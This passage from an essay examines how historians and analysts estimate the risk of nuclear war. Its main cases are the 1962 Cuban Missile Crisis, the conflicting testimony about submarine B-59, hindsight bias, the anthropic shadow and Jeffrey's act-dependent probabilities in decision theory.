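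This calculation assumes that crises stayed equally dangerous, which neither side believes. Structuralists think the blocs were hardening, while Lebow thinks the worst moment was about to pass. His argument is well supported for the summer of 1914, since the archduke's opposition to war is well documented, but for later years he has to guess at decisions that nobody faced.

### The odds that participants gave in 1962

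On 16 October 1962, President Kennedy learned that an American U-2 spy plane had photographed Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. On 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove them. Kennedy's most quoted estimate of the danger reached the public through his speechwriter, Theodore Sorensen. In *Kennedy* (1965), published after the president's death, Sorensen reported a remark Kennedy made after the crisis, that the odds of the Soviets going "all the way to war" had seemed to him somewhere between one in three and even. The remark is about war and does not mention nuclear weapons.

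Other participants gave lower figures. Bundy wrote in *Danger and Survival* (1988) that the risk of escalation to nuclear weapons might have been as large as one in a hundred, which he still considered far too large. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on the crisis as a Pentagon consultant, recalls in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) that Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defense, put it at one in ten. General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, later said he had been too sure of American superiority to worry much about the outcome.

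Kennedy and Bundy were estimating the probabilities of different events, so they do not strictly contradict each other. But if the probability of war was between a third and a half, and that of nuclear escalation was only 1%, then only 2 or 3% of the possible wars would have gone nuclear. That is hard to believe now, because four years after Bundy published his figure, a Soviet general told American veterans of the crisis that Soviet forces in Cuba had held nuclear weapons for battlefield use.

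### Where October could have turned

Kennedy at first favoured an air strike, but on 22 October he announced a naval blockade. He wanted to limit the loss of life and give Khrushchev time to reflect, according to *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, a survey of the historical literature (Morgan 2023). The general in charge of tactical air forces had also told him that even a large strike would destroy only 90 to 95% of the missiles. The Joint Chiefs wanted to attack anyway, and the Air Force chief, Curtis LeMay, told Kennedy that a blockade was almost as bad as appeasement at Munich. The choice was less calculated than these reasons suggest. The sociologist David Gibson studied recordings of the meetings and found that Kennedy's advisers reached agreement partly by no longer discussing some of the risks, including that of having to bomb working missiles if the blockade failed.

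Two earlier decisions had narrowed Kennedy's options. In September he had publicly warned the Soviets against putting offensive weapons in Cuba. Bernstein, in *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later*, quotes him telling his advisers on 16 October that he should have said "we don't care". Officials had also stopped direct U-2 flights over central Cuba for five weeks, just as the missiles were arriving, because they feared losing a plane. Continuing the flights would have been a small change, and it might have given Kennedy weeks more for diplomacy.

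An invasion force would have faced weapons that American planners did not expect. According to Morgan, the Soviets sent 164 nuclear warheads to Cuba, of which 104 were for short-range missiles and bombers. One detachment had three cruise missiles near the American naval base at Guantánamo, each with a warhead about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Morgan thinks an invasion would probably have led to nuclear war in one of three ways. The Soviets might have destroyed Guantánamo, Moscow might have authorised nuclear weapons to save its troops, or local officers might have fired without permission. The cruise missile warheads had no locks, so a lieutenant and a couple of technicians could have launched a missile.

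Historians disagree about whether the Soviet commander in Cuba, General Issa Pliyev, ever had authority to use these weapons himself. Morgan says he did at first. In *The use and abuse of the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Engelsberg Ideas), the historian Sergey Radchenko traces this claim to instructions drafted on 8 September that nobody signed or sent. He concludes that Pliyev probably never had the authority, and that on 22 October Moscow explicitly forbade him to use any nuclear weapon. Radchenko's case is stronger than Morgan's on the question of authority, but it is weaker evidence of what officers would have done under bombardment. An air strike launched before Kennedy's speech might also well have arrived before the ban.

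On 27 October a Soviet crew shot down a U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. Khrushchev had forbidden this, but the crew expected an invasion at any hour. Pliyev was unavailable, so his deputy approved the shot. Kennedy had said earlier that he would answer such an attack by bombing the missile site, but he decided to wait. Glaeser (2025), in *Driving Toward Nuclear War*, treats the episode as evidence that both leaders were losing command of their forces while each assumed the other was still in control, so either could mistake a local officer's decision for a deliberate escalation. Kennedy did make that mistake, but he still did not retaliate. He might have found a second shooting harder to ignore.

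By then Khrushchev had made two offers. He first proposed to remove the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. Then, apparently after reading a column in which the American journalist Walter Lippmann suggested a swap, he also asked the United States to remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. Most of Kennedy's advisers opposed the swap. Kennedy promised in a formal letter not to invade Cuba, and sent his brother Robert to tell the Soviet ambassador secretly that the Jupiters would leave within months. Khrushchev accepted on the morning of 28 October.

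How near this came to war depends on what Kennedy would have done after a refusal. Morgan says Kennedy intended to order air strikes and an invasion, and had told the military to be ready on 29 or 30 October. Glaeser also judges an invasion more likely than not, because American politicians had spent years competing to look tough on communism and Kennedy could hardly accept the missiles. But Kennedy had also prepared a way to concede more. He had Andrew Cordier, a former United Nations official, stand by to get the UN to propose the Turkish swap publicly, so that Kennedy could accept it without seeming to give in to Moscow. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, revealed this plan only in 1987, and historians rely heavily on his word. If Rusk remembered correctly, Kennedy had at least not settled on an attack.

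### Submarine B-59

While the leaders bargained, American ships were hunting B-59, a Soviet diesel submarine that carried one nuclear torpedo. They signaled it to surface by dropping practice depth charges, each about as strong as a hand grenade. Washington had told Moscow what the signals meant, but the submarine captains do not seem to have received the message. On B-59 the batteries were nearly flat and men were fainting in the heat.

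The most dramatic account comes from Vadim Orlov, who led the radio intercept team on board. Mozgovoi (2002) published Orlov's recollections in *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots*. Orlov says that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have begun, ordered his men to ready the nuclear torpedo and shouted, "We're going to blast them now!" According to Orlov, Savitsky then controlled his anger, consulted the political officer and Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, and decided to surface. Svetlana Savranskaya's *New Sources on the Role of Soviet Submarines in the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2005) brought the story to a wider scholarly audience. In *The Cuban Missile Crisis Revisited*, Sherwin concluded from it that the world avoided nuclear war because "a random selection process" had put Arkhipov on that submarine.

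Later research places the critical moment after the submarine surfaced. National Security Archive (2022) is a collection of documents that cites Savranskaya's interviews and includes Arkhipov's only known public statement, a talk he gave in 1997. In this version, B-59 came up at night to recharge. Savitsky climbed into the conning tower with Arkhipov and encountered searchlights, low-flying aircraft and gunfire close to the hull. Believing he was under attack, he ordered an urgent dive and called for the nuclear torpedo. But a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, who could see that the Americans were only signalling, called Savitsky back and calmed him. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

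The details differ greatly in how well witnesses support them:

| Detail | Who reports it | Where the witness was |
|---|---|---|
| Savitsky's shouted threat, in those words | Orlov | On board, but not in the conning tower |
| Searchlights and gunfire after surfacing | Arkhipov; also Ryurik Ketov, another captain | Arkhipov was in the tower; Ketov was on a different submarine |
| The order to dive and prepare the nuclear torpedo | Ketov, and three men from B-59, including Orlov | None was in the tower |
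| The blocked stairway | Ketov, in a 2012 interview | On a different submarine |

Orlov is the only source for the exact words of the threat, and the Archive attributes the account of the blocked stairway to Ketov, who was not there. Arkhipov, the best-placed witness, never confirmed that Savitsky called for the nuclear torpedo. He said only that the captain could have dived on instinct and then, believing himself at war, used his weapons. Arkhipov had reasons to say little, so his silence is weak evidence either way. In *Vice-Admiral Vasili Arkhipov Presentation at the Conference on the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Arkhipov (1997) begins by claiming that the newspaper that first printed the story was trying to blacken the Soviet navy.

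Popular retellings often add a vote. In the Arms Control Wonk (2010) version, three officers had agreed to fire only if they were unanimous, and Arkhipov cast the only vote against. Orlov describes only a consultation, after which the captain made his own decision.

Voorhees (2023), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at Sea*, compares nine published accounts and finds many contradictions. He concludes that nobody on board B-59 deserves to be called "the man who saved the world", and that luck was not the reason the encounter ended peacefully. The contradictions support his first conclusion better than his second. They weaken the claim that Savitsky nearly fired, but unreliable testimony can't establish that he was never likely to. Morgan, who regards the crisis as a whole as a near miss, also thinks B-59 was not as close to firing as historians used to believe. Radchenko endorses another historian's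 judgement that the chance of nuclear war from Savitsky's actions was "exceedingly small".

Five things had to happen for the order to lead to a nuclear exchange. The order had to reach the torpedo crew, the crew had to obey, the weapon had to work and hit its target, Washington had to answer with nuclear weapons, and Moscow had to reply in kind. If each step had an even chance once the previous one had happened, the probability of a nuclear exchange after the order would be about 3%. The fourth step may have been more likely than that. Thirty years later, Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, said that nobody should believe American forces would have taken a nuclear attack without responding with nuclear weapons.

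### Prudence, luck or deterrence

The first histories came from Kennedy's own circle and credited him with brilliant management. The White House recordings support part of that praise. Kennedy repeatedly asks what Khrushchev wants, and on 27 October he keeps returning to the Turkish swap against the advice of most of those present. But he and his advisers did not know about the crisis's worst dangers, including the short-range warheads and B-59's torpedo. The early accounts left out the secret deal over Turkey, which McNamara and Rusk went on denying for years, so readers learned that firmness had won, when Kennedy had also made a concession. According to CWIHP Bulletin (2024), McNamara was challenging the very idea of crisis management by 1986.

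McNamara came to believe that both sides had "absolutely lucked out" (quoted in Hatfield 2013, *Luck in war*). Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who had advised Kennedy during the crisis, had already called the result "plain dumb luck" in 1969, but he had wanted an air strike and thought the president's softer policy had worked by good fortune. Modern writers point instead to the failures of command on 27 October. In *Facing Nuclear War* (2023), Lebow and the political scientist Benoît Pelopidas argue that careful counterfactual analysis puts the risk of unintended escalation higher than people generally assume.

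A critic can answer that this method makes disaster look likelier with every new route the analyst describes, an effect psychologists have found in experiments with experts. Anyone who lists ten ways a war could have started should also list what stood in the way of each. In *Martin J. Sherwin gives a reinterpretation of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Sherwin (2020) first gives several reasons other than luck for the peaceful end, including that neither leader wanted war and that Kennedy rejected the Joint Chiefs' advice to attack.

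Theodore Voorhees, a Washington lawyer, disagrees with the luck school. According to History News Network's 2020 review of his book *The Silent Guns of Two Octobers*, he argues that fear of nuclear weapons "virtually guaranteed" a quick settlement. Kennedy and Khrushchev each controlled the terms and could overrule their advisers, and both knew that the United States had many times more warheads. In October 1961, they had ended a standoff between about sixty Soviet and American tanks in Berlin within hours. Deterrence theorists such as Kenneth Waltz argue more generally that nuclear weapons produce caution because even a reckless leader can see how destructive a war would be. Khrushchev's behaviour fits this well. He was horrified when Castro urged him to launch a nuclear strike if the Americans invaded. According to Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali's *One Hell of a Gamble* (1997),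 he was already proposing retreat at a meeting when news of Robert Kennedy's offer arrived.

The reviewer, a historian who has listened to hundreds of hours of Kennedy's recordings, agrees that the president would never have chosen nuclear war, but objects that the leaders could not control everything beneath them. The Soviet embassy in Washington had to send its coded messages by commercial telegram, which could take 8 to 12 hours. At least one Soviet commander in Cuba moved nuclear warheads to his missile base without Moscow's permission. Voorhees also infers too much from the outcome when he suggests that the crisis may have proved how safe the world had become, since a crisis with a 30% chance of war ends peacefully 70% of the time.

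These writers can all accept that neither leader wanted a nuclear war, but they disagree about how far the result depended on anything else. The prudence and deterrence views differ on what would have happened if Kennedy had followed the majority of his advisers and offered nothing on Turkey. If prudence was decisive, an attack might have followed two or three days later, whereas if deterrence was decisive, Khrushchev would have withdrawn anyway. Fursenko and Naftali's evidence favours withdrawal, but only as a deliberate decision by Khrushchev, and the luck school is mainly worried about officers who acted without a decision from him.

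### What luck adds to contingency

In *The unbearable lightness of luck* (2017), Pelopidas uses "luck" more narrowly than "contingency". He applies it to cases where disaster was avoided, but not through anyone's control, either because the safeguards had no effect on the outcome or because their failure prevented disaster. For example, if a surgeon's skill only just saves a patient in a difficult operation, the patient's survival is contingent but not lucky in this sense. It would be lucky if the patient survived because the surgeon picked up the wrong drug.

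Kennedy's restraint after the loss of the U-2 was control in this sense, and a blocked stairway was luck. Arkhipov's role is harder to classify. Calming a captain is part of a senior officer's job, but the navy did not put him on B-59 as a safeguard against that captain, and the other three submarines in the group carried the same kind of torpedo without him aboard. His presence was luck from Moscow's point of view, because Khrushchev had no influence over what he did, but within the submarine the chain of command worked properly.

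Unlike luck, control gives some reason to expect the next crisis to end well, as long as the people and procedures are still in place. Pelopidas complains that people credit control whenever a crisis ends safely, and so become too confident that they can manage the next one. His critics can reply that a well-designed system has several barriers because any one of them may fail. When one fails and the next holds, the result may look like luck to someone who studies only the one that failed.

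A false alarm in 1983 raises the same problem. On 26 September, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer in a bunker south of Moscow when new Soviet warning satellites reported one American missile launch and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm, reasoning that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. He was right, as the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket engines. The evidence for the alarm is stronger than the evidence for the threat on B-59, because Petrov told the story himself and Yuri Votintsev, the general then in charge of missile defence, confirmed it. But Petrov had no authority to launch anything, and ground radar would have shown no missiles a few minutes later. Judging alarms was also his job, which makes this a case of control. On the other hand, he later said he had been far from certain, and that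 a more conventionally trained officer might have reported an attack.

### A number, a range or an ordering

Radchenko holds that "it is impossible to put a number on something that did not happen". He is right if he means a measured frequency. But he also writes that the world is probably less dangerous now than it was in 1962, and he agrees that the chance of war from B-59 was exceedingly small. Both are judgements of probability, though without figures. A historian can state a credence about 1962 just as they can about next year, but equally careful people can read the same documents and reach very different credences.

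The chance of nuclear war through a failed bargain alone can be estimated by multiplying three probabilities, using figures chosen to reflect the disagreements above rather than taken from any historian. The chance that Khrushchev would have held out until the end of October might be 5% or 30%. The chance that Kennedy would then have attacked might be 20%, for someone impressed by the Cordier plan, or 60%, for someone who agrees with Glaeser. The chance that an attack would have led to the use of a nuclear weapon might be 20% if Moscow's ban held, or 70% if Morgan is right about frightened local commanders. Multiplying the low figures gives 0.2%, and multiplying the high ones gives nearly 13%. Bundy's one in a hundred and Nitze's one in ten both fall within this range. Kennedy's odds fall outside it, but they were odds of war, and he had to guess at Soviet intentions that historians can now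 partly infer from the notes of Kremlin meetings.

The evidence for ranking these risks is much stronger than the evidence for assigning them probabilities. On almost any view of Pliyev's authority, an invasion would have been more dangerous than the blockade. A local officer was more likely to start a nuclear war than either leader was to choose one, and 27 October was more dangerous than an ordinary day that year. Such comparisons can be enough for a decision. Kennedy did not need to know whether an invasion carried a 20% or a 70% risk of nuclear war to prefer a blockade that left him time to negotiate.

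An estimate of the yearly risk needs an actual figure for how often a major crisis leads to nuclear use. Hellman's calculation for Cuban crises used 10 to 50%. The upper end matches Kennedy's "even", although Kennedy was speaking of war in general. Replacing Hellman's range with Bundy's one in a hundred gives a risk of about 0.02% a year, a tenth of Hellman's lowest result.

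## What experts make of close calls

Specialists may disagree about October 1962 partly because of the general beliefs they bring to it. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies expert judgement, and Lebow investigated this through surveys of experts and experiments on them in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2001). A covering law is a general rule that explains many historical cases, for example that states unite against any power that threatens to dominate them, or that nuclear deterrence prevents major wars. A close call is awkward for anyone who believes such a law, because it implies that the outcome the law explains almost didn't happen.

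The first two surveys covered 87 specialists, and the third covered 63. The more firmly experts believed in a law, the more they tended to reject close calls that would have broken it. Experts with a high need for closure, who want definite answers and dislike ambiguity, also tended to reject such close calls.

The link between believing in a law and doubting close calls may not reflect bias. Someone with good evidence from many other cases that deterrence works has some reason to doubt that it nearly failed over Cuba. Need for closure is harder to justify as a reason for doubt, because a preference for definite answers is not evidence about what Khrushchev would have done. But nobody knows which close calls were really close, so the surveys cannot show which experts judged better.

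### Dividing up the ways a crisis could have ended

In the experiments, Tetlock and Lebow asked experts to go back through the missile crisis and judge, date by date, how likely a peaceful ending and the more violent alternatives had been. When experts judged all the violent endings together, the two probabilities added up to roughly 100%, as they should. Tetlock and Lebow also had experts imagine the violent endings in detail and divide them by how far the fighting spread, how many people it killed and whether anyone used nuclear weapons. The probabilities of the separate violent endings then added up to much more than experts gave for violence as a whole, and including the probability of peace brought the total to well over 100%.

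Support theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler published in 1994, explains why. It holds that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and not to the events themselves. A description gains support from whatever evidence and examples it brings to mind. The judged probability of A as against B is

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)),

where s is the support for each description. "A violent ending" brings few examples to mind. "An invasion in which a Soviet officer destroys Guantánamo" reminds the reader of a route to disaster that the general phrase left out, and makes that route vivid. The supports of the specific descriptions therefore usually add up to more than the support of the general one. In one of Tversky and Koehler's studies, students gave a 58% probability that a randomly chosen death had a natural cause. Their figures for heart disease, cancer and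 other natural causes added up to 73%.

Suppose an expert gives the missile crisis an 80% chance of a peaceful ending and a 20% chance of a violent one. Asked about particular kinds of violence, she gives:

| Ending | Probability |
|---|---|
| Conventional fighting confined to Cuba | 10% |
| Conventional fighting that spreads to Berlin or elsewhere | 8% |
| Limited use of nuclear weapons | 7% |
| General nuclear war | 5% |
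| All violent endings, added up | 30% |

The parts add up to ten points more than the whole, so with the 80% for peace her total is 110%. If she were willing to bet at these odds, a bookmaker could sell her a ticket on each of the five endings for $110 in total. Exactly one ticket would pay out $100, so she would lose $10 however the crisis ended.

The sum shows that she made a mistake, but not where. The 20% may have been too low because she had forgotten some routes to war, in which case dividing the category improved her estimate. Or the 30% may be too high because each route seemed more likely while she was concentrating on it. Scaling the estimates to total 100% puts violence at about 27%, but that result depends on her dividing only the violent endings. If she also listed peaceful endings, such as a public swap of missiles, a secret one or a quiet Soviet retreat, her estimate for peace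 would probably grow too. An analyst who wants a figure for 1962 should therefore divide the peaceful and violent endings in similar detail, or at least report how much the answer changes with the division.

Tetlock and Lebow found that subdivision had more effect on experts with a low need for closure. These experts were also readier to accept close calls, which suggests a trade-off. Closed-minded experts may give probabilities that add up but show little interest in how history might have gone differently, while open-minded experts may take so many alternatives seriously that their probabilities add up to more than 100%. Tetlock's later book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) gives some reason to prefer the open-minded, since experts who drew on many ideas forecast political events better than those who relied on one big idea. But exercises in imagining scenarios also inflated their forecasts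 more. Open-minded experts can catch this error in a minute by adding up their probabilities, but closed-minded experts have no comparable way to find the possibilities they have dismissed too quickly.

### Knowing how it ended

Experts on the 1962 crisis also know that it ended peacefully, and this knowledge may make peace seem to have been more likely all along. Psychologists call this effect hindsight bias. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003) reprints the classic experiments from 1975. Students in Israel read a 150-word account of the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then gave probabilities for four possible endings. Students who were not told the result gave a British victory a probability of 33.8%, while those whose account included a sentence saying the British had won gave it 57.2%. Baruch Fischhoff falsely told other groups that the Gurkhas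 had won or that the war had ended in one of two kinds of stalemate, and these students also gave higher probabilities to the ending they had read. He repeated the experiment with a near-riot in Atlanta and two cases from psychotherapy. In all 24 comparisons, reporting an ending raised the probability that readers gave it, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

The reported ending also changed which facts seemed important. One fact in the account was that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who believed the British had won rated its relevance at 5.78 out of 7, compared with 4.11 among those who believed the Gurkhas had won.

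It can be sensible to change a probability after learning the result. Fischhoff grants that someone who has seen the Gurkhas win two of four such wars may reasonably raise their estimate of the Gurkhas' chances after hearing that they have won another. His second experiment avoids this problem. He told students an ending but asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it, so the right answer did not depend on who had won. They still rated the reported ending 9.2 points more likely than students who had not been told it did. In a third experiment, students guessed what uninformed students elsewhere had said, and the gap was 8.7 points.

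Attempts to repeat the second experiment have had mixed results. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, found the effect among 890 people, averaging 0.60 standard deviations. *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025) tested 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference in the main comparisons, although pooling them gave a small effect of 0.12. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an online record of replications, lists one success and two failures. The two failures may be the same experiment, since both also studied symptoms of depression and report the main result in almost the same words. Guilbault and colleagues (2004) combined 95 studies of hindsight bias and found an average effect of 0.39. The bias therefore looks real, but its size in any particular case is uncertain.

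In Fischhoff's first experiment, telling people that an ending had happened roughly doubled the odds they gave it. If hindsight has had the same effect on a historian who now gives peace in 1962 a 90% probability, she would have given it about 82% without knowing the result, and a violent ending 18% instead of 10%. Hindsight makes the crisis look safer, and listing violent endings makes it look more dangerous, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out. A historian influenced by both still has to judge how much each has affected her estimate.

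### Near misses as reassurance

People who manage dangerous systems often take a near miss as good news. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, define a near miss as an event in which chance helped to avert a failure. They asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager similarly for the near miss and the success, but significantly differently for the failure. Pilots reacted similarly in an experiment reported by PsyPost. The 142 pilots received stories about colleagues who took off in doubtful weather without an instrument rating, the qualification for flying in cloud. The stories began identically but ended differently, and the pilots treated a close call much like a safe flight.

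Dillon and Tinsley then tested whether near misses change what people do. In one experiment, they showed two groups failure data about a mission and gave only one group an extra paragraph about near misses. Across these studies, people with near-miss information felt safer and chose the riskier option more often than people without it, even though they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. This matters for anyone who relies on stated probabilities, because a commander could keep saying that an accidental launch has a 1% chance each year while taking fewer precautions against it.

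Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in its booster rockets on several flights. In one case the gas had eaten a third of the way through a seal, and NASA managers described this as a safety factor of three. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated the disaster, replied that the designers had never intended the seals to erode at all, so erosion was a sign that something was wrong.

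A near miss can make people either more or less careful. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) studied decisions about hurricane evacuation, Caribbean cruises in hurricane season and deep-water oil drilling. People took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen, and fewer when they saw it as one that almost did. Washington and Moscow seem to have seen the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as a disaster that almost happened, since within a year they had set up a direct communications link and agreed to limit nuclear tests.

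But caution after a near miss can also do harm. One reader of Schneier's (2015) *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, which reproduces the study's summary, gave the example of Houston. Hundreds of thousands of people fled the city before Hurricane Rita, soon after Hurricane Katrina, and some died on the way. The reader expected Houstonians to respond differently to the next hurricane, and thought this would not always be a mistake.

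Relief after a near miss is justified if people learn mainly that a safeguard works, but not if they learn mainly that the danger is more frequent than they thought. Suppose an analyst thinks the chance of a dangerous false alarm is either 10% or 1% a year, and considers the two equally likely. She also thinks the officers on duty would fail to recognise a false alarm either half the time or 2% of the time, again with equal probability. Her averages are 5.5% and 26%, so she puts the yearly risk at 1.43%. If a false alarm then happens and an officer recognises it, she should think both that alarms are more frequent (9.2% a year) and that officers are more reliable (an 18% failure rate). Her estimate of the yearly risk rises to 1.67%, whereas a year without an alarm would have lowered it to 1.37%. If she had already known how often alarms happen, the same event would have lowered her estimate,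 because she would have learned only about the officers.

### What surviving ten crises proves

Fischhoff remarks that nobody could refute someone who put the chance of a thermonuclear war during the 1960s at zero, 7% or 98.6%. The only estimate that events proved wrong was 100%. The absence of war didn't disprove the other estimates, but it can still make some much less credible than others.

Suppose there have been ten crises, each with the same risk r of ending in nuclear war. The probability of avoiding war in all ten is (1 − r)^10, which is 1.7% if r is one in three, the lower end of Kennedy's range, and 90% if r is one in a hundred. Avoiding war every time is therefore about 52 times as probable at the lower risk. Someone who initially thought the two values equally likely should now be 98% confident in one in a hundred. Even someone who initially favoured one in three by ten to one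 should now be about 84% confident in the lower figure.

The record helps much less in choosing between moderate risks. If r is 10%, the chance of getting through all ten crises is 35%, so the record favours 1% over 10% by a factor of only 2.6. A factor of twenty would take more than thirty peaceful crises. Yet Bundy and Nitze disagreed mostly about the difference between 1% and 10%.

The record does not refute Kennedy's estimate either, because his odds were for one crisis, which most historians consider the worst of the Cold War. If that crisis had a one in three chance of nuclear war and the other nine each had a one in a hundred chance, the probability of getting through all ten without nuclear war was 61%, so that outcome is not surprising. The record does count against the claim that every crisis was as dangerous as Kennedy thought this one was.

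The count of ten crises is also a judgement. An analyst who counts every threat of force as a crisis will find many more than ten and infer a low risk for each, while one who counts only the Cuban crisis of 1962 will learn very little from its peaceful end. The average risk of past crises also overstates the risk of the next one if leaders became more careful after Cuba, and could understate it if they have since forgotten what they learned.

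### The objection that only survivors can do the sum

A more basic objection is that if nuclear war would have killed everyone, anyone who looks back at ten crises must find that all of them ended peacefully, whether the risk was one in three or one in a hundred. The peaceful record is therefore not evidence for one estimate over the other.

The astronomer Milan Ćirković and the philosophers Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom developed this argument in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), which is mainly about natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and very large volcanic eruptions. Let P be the probability that some kind of catastrophe happened during a given stretch of the past, and let Q be the probability that such a catastrophe would have prevented anyone from being here now. Among possible worlds that contain observers today, the proportion with that catastrophe in their past is

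P(1 − Q) / (1 − PQ).

If a catastrophe has a 50% chance of happening (P) and a 90% chance of leaving no observers if it does (Q), only about 9% of surviving observers will find one in their past. Observers who estimated the danger from their own history would therefore tend to underestimate it by a factor of more than five. The error grows with Q, and as Q approaches 1, surviving observers almost never find a catastrophe in their past, however common such catastrophes are.

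For nuclear crises, the simplest reply is that Q was far below 1. A nuclear war in 1962 would very probably have left people alive, in the southern hemisphere at least, who could have recorded that a crisis had ended in war. Suppose that if any of the ten crises had led to war, there was some chance that nobody would now be left to ask about it. The calculation can then include only the histories in which somebody is left:

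| Chance that war leaves nobody to ask | Peaceful record if r is one in three | Peaceful record if r is one in a hundred | Factor favouring one in a hundred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.7% | 90% | 52 |
| 50% | 3.4% | 95% | 28 |
| 90% | 15% | 99% | 6.6 |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 1 |

Even by the objectors' own method, the peaceful record keeps more than half its weight as evidence if a war had an even chance of causing human extinction, and it loses all its weight only if extinction was certain. But someone may reply that what matters is whether *she* would have been alive to ask the question. That chance was much smaller for a person who lives near a likely target, or whose parents did.

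A stronger reply is that survival is evidence about the risk even if a catastrophe would have left no one alive to observe it. The philosopher John Leslie imagines a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty expert marksmen, all of whom miss. She could never have observed being hit, but she should still suspect that they meant to miss, because she was far more likely to survive if they did. Similarly, someone unsure about the risk before the ten crises would have expected a 90% chance of surviving them all at the lower risk and a 1.7% chance at the higher one. Having survived, she should think the lower risk more likely than she did before.

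The objectors can answer that the prisoner existed before the shooting, whereas most people alive today did not exist in 1962 and never waited to find out whether they would survive. Perhaps they should therefore take their own existence as given. They would then be more like someone who studies a lake with a net that catches only large fish, where a catch of large fish is no evidence of how many small ones there are. Teruji Thomas, in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), rejects the comparison and argues that our inability to observe our own extinction does not bias estimates of the risk. The prisoner's case seems the better guide, since it would be strange if a woman of eighty and her granddaughter had to draw different conclusions about the danger in 1962 from the same historical evidence. Philosophers who take existence as given still disagree.

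Analysts can avoid part of this dispute by using evidence that would be visible whether or not the danger was high. Astronomers, for example, can count craters on the Moon, where an impact would not have killed human observers. For nuclear war, the nearest equivalent is the record of failures that stopped short of war. If each of ten crises had carried a one in three risk, survivors should find many episodes in which every safeguard but the last failed. Officials can also count false alarms and unauthorised launches of conventional weapons. The evidence about what happened on B-59 therefore bears on the size of the risk as well as on who deserves credit for preventing war.

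## Probabilities that depend on what the decision maker does

A government's decision whether to build nuclear weapons may affect the probability of war, whereas a historian's account cannot change how dangerous October 1962 was. In the first chapter of his 1965 book *The Logic of Decision*, in a section called "Dominance, and a Fallacy", the American philosopher Richard Jeffrey used the government's decision to expose a common mistake.

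Suppose a government must either arm or disarm, and that either war or peace follows. It values the four results like this (the numbers are illustrative and not Jeffrey's own):

| | War | Peace |
|---|---|---|
| Disarm | 10 | 100 |
| Arm | 0 | 90 |

Disarming is better than arming by 10 whether war comes or peace lasts, so decision theorists say that it dominates arming. If the probability of war is p whatever the government does, the government should disarm. Disarming then has an expected value of 10p + 100(1 − p), or 100 − 90p, and arming has an expected value of 90 − 90p, so disarming is better by 10 for every value of p.

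But supporters of deterrence think that weapons make war less likely. If war is 50% likely after disarming and 10% likely after arming, disarming is worth 55 and arming is worth 81. In a passage quoted in *Commonplaces and Comments 5* (2011), a blog post about the book, Jeffrey argues that the case for disarming needs the extra premise that war is equally likely whether the government arms or disarms.

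Arming could also make war more likely by frightening a rival into attacking. If war is 10% likely after disarming and 50% likely after arming, disarming has the higher expected value, 91 to 45. With these values, arming is the better choice only if it lowers the probability of war by more than 11 percentage points, so the example favours neither policy. Jeffrey notes that someone who wants disarmament could defend the original argument by claiming that weapons deter deliberate attacks but cause accidental wars. For instance, arming might cut the risk of attack from 6% to 1% but add a 5% risk of accidental war, leaving the total at 6%. This is an empirical claim, and its supporters need to defend it with evidence about rivals and warning systems.

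Jeffrey was revising an older theory, published by the statistician Leonard Savage in 1954, that multiplies the value of each result by the unconditional probability of the state of the world that produces it. Titelbaum's *Decision Theory* illustrates Savage's theory with someone who thinks rain is 30% likely and is deciding whether to take an umbrella. One probability of rain is enough because carrying an umbrella does not affect the weather. Jeffrey replaced P(war) with P(war | act), the probability of war given the act. This makes the probability of war act-dependent, meaning that it differs according to which act the decision maker chooses.

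The same problem can be written with fixed probabilities. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the rival will attack whether or not the country disarms, a 40% chance that it will attack only if the country disarms, and a 50% chance that it will never attack. The government's choice does not change which kind of rival it faces. The expected values are still 55 for disarming and 81 for arming, but disarming no longer dominates, because against a rival that attacks only disarmed countries, disarming is worth 10 and arming is worth 90. So a government can treat its rival's character as fixed and still recognize that its own choice affects the risk of war.

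### Signs of war and causes of war

P(war | arm) can be high because weapons cause wars, or because governments buy weapons when they expect a war. Suppose half of all countries have a hostile neighbour. Of these, 90% arm, and arming cuts their risk of war from 60% to 30%. The other half have a friendly neighbour. Only 10% of them arm, and arming cuts their risk from 2% to 1%. Across all countries, 27% of those that arm have a war, compared with 8% of those that do not, even though arming halves every country's risk. If a government with a hostile neighbour mistook these figures for the effects of its choice, it would disarm and get an expected value of 46 instead of 63. Readers of conditional forecasts can make the same mistake.

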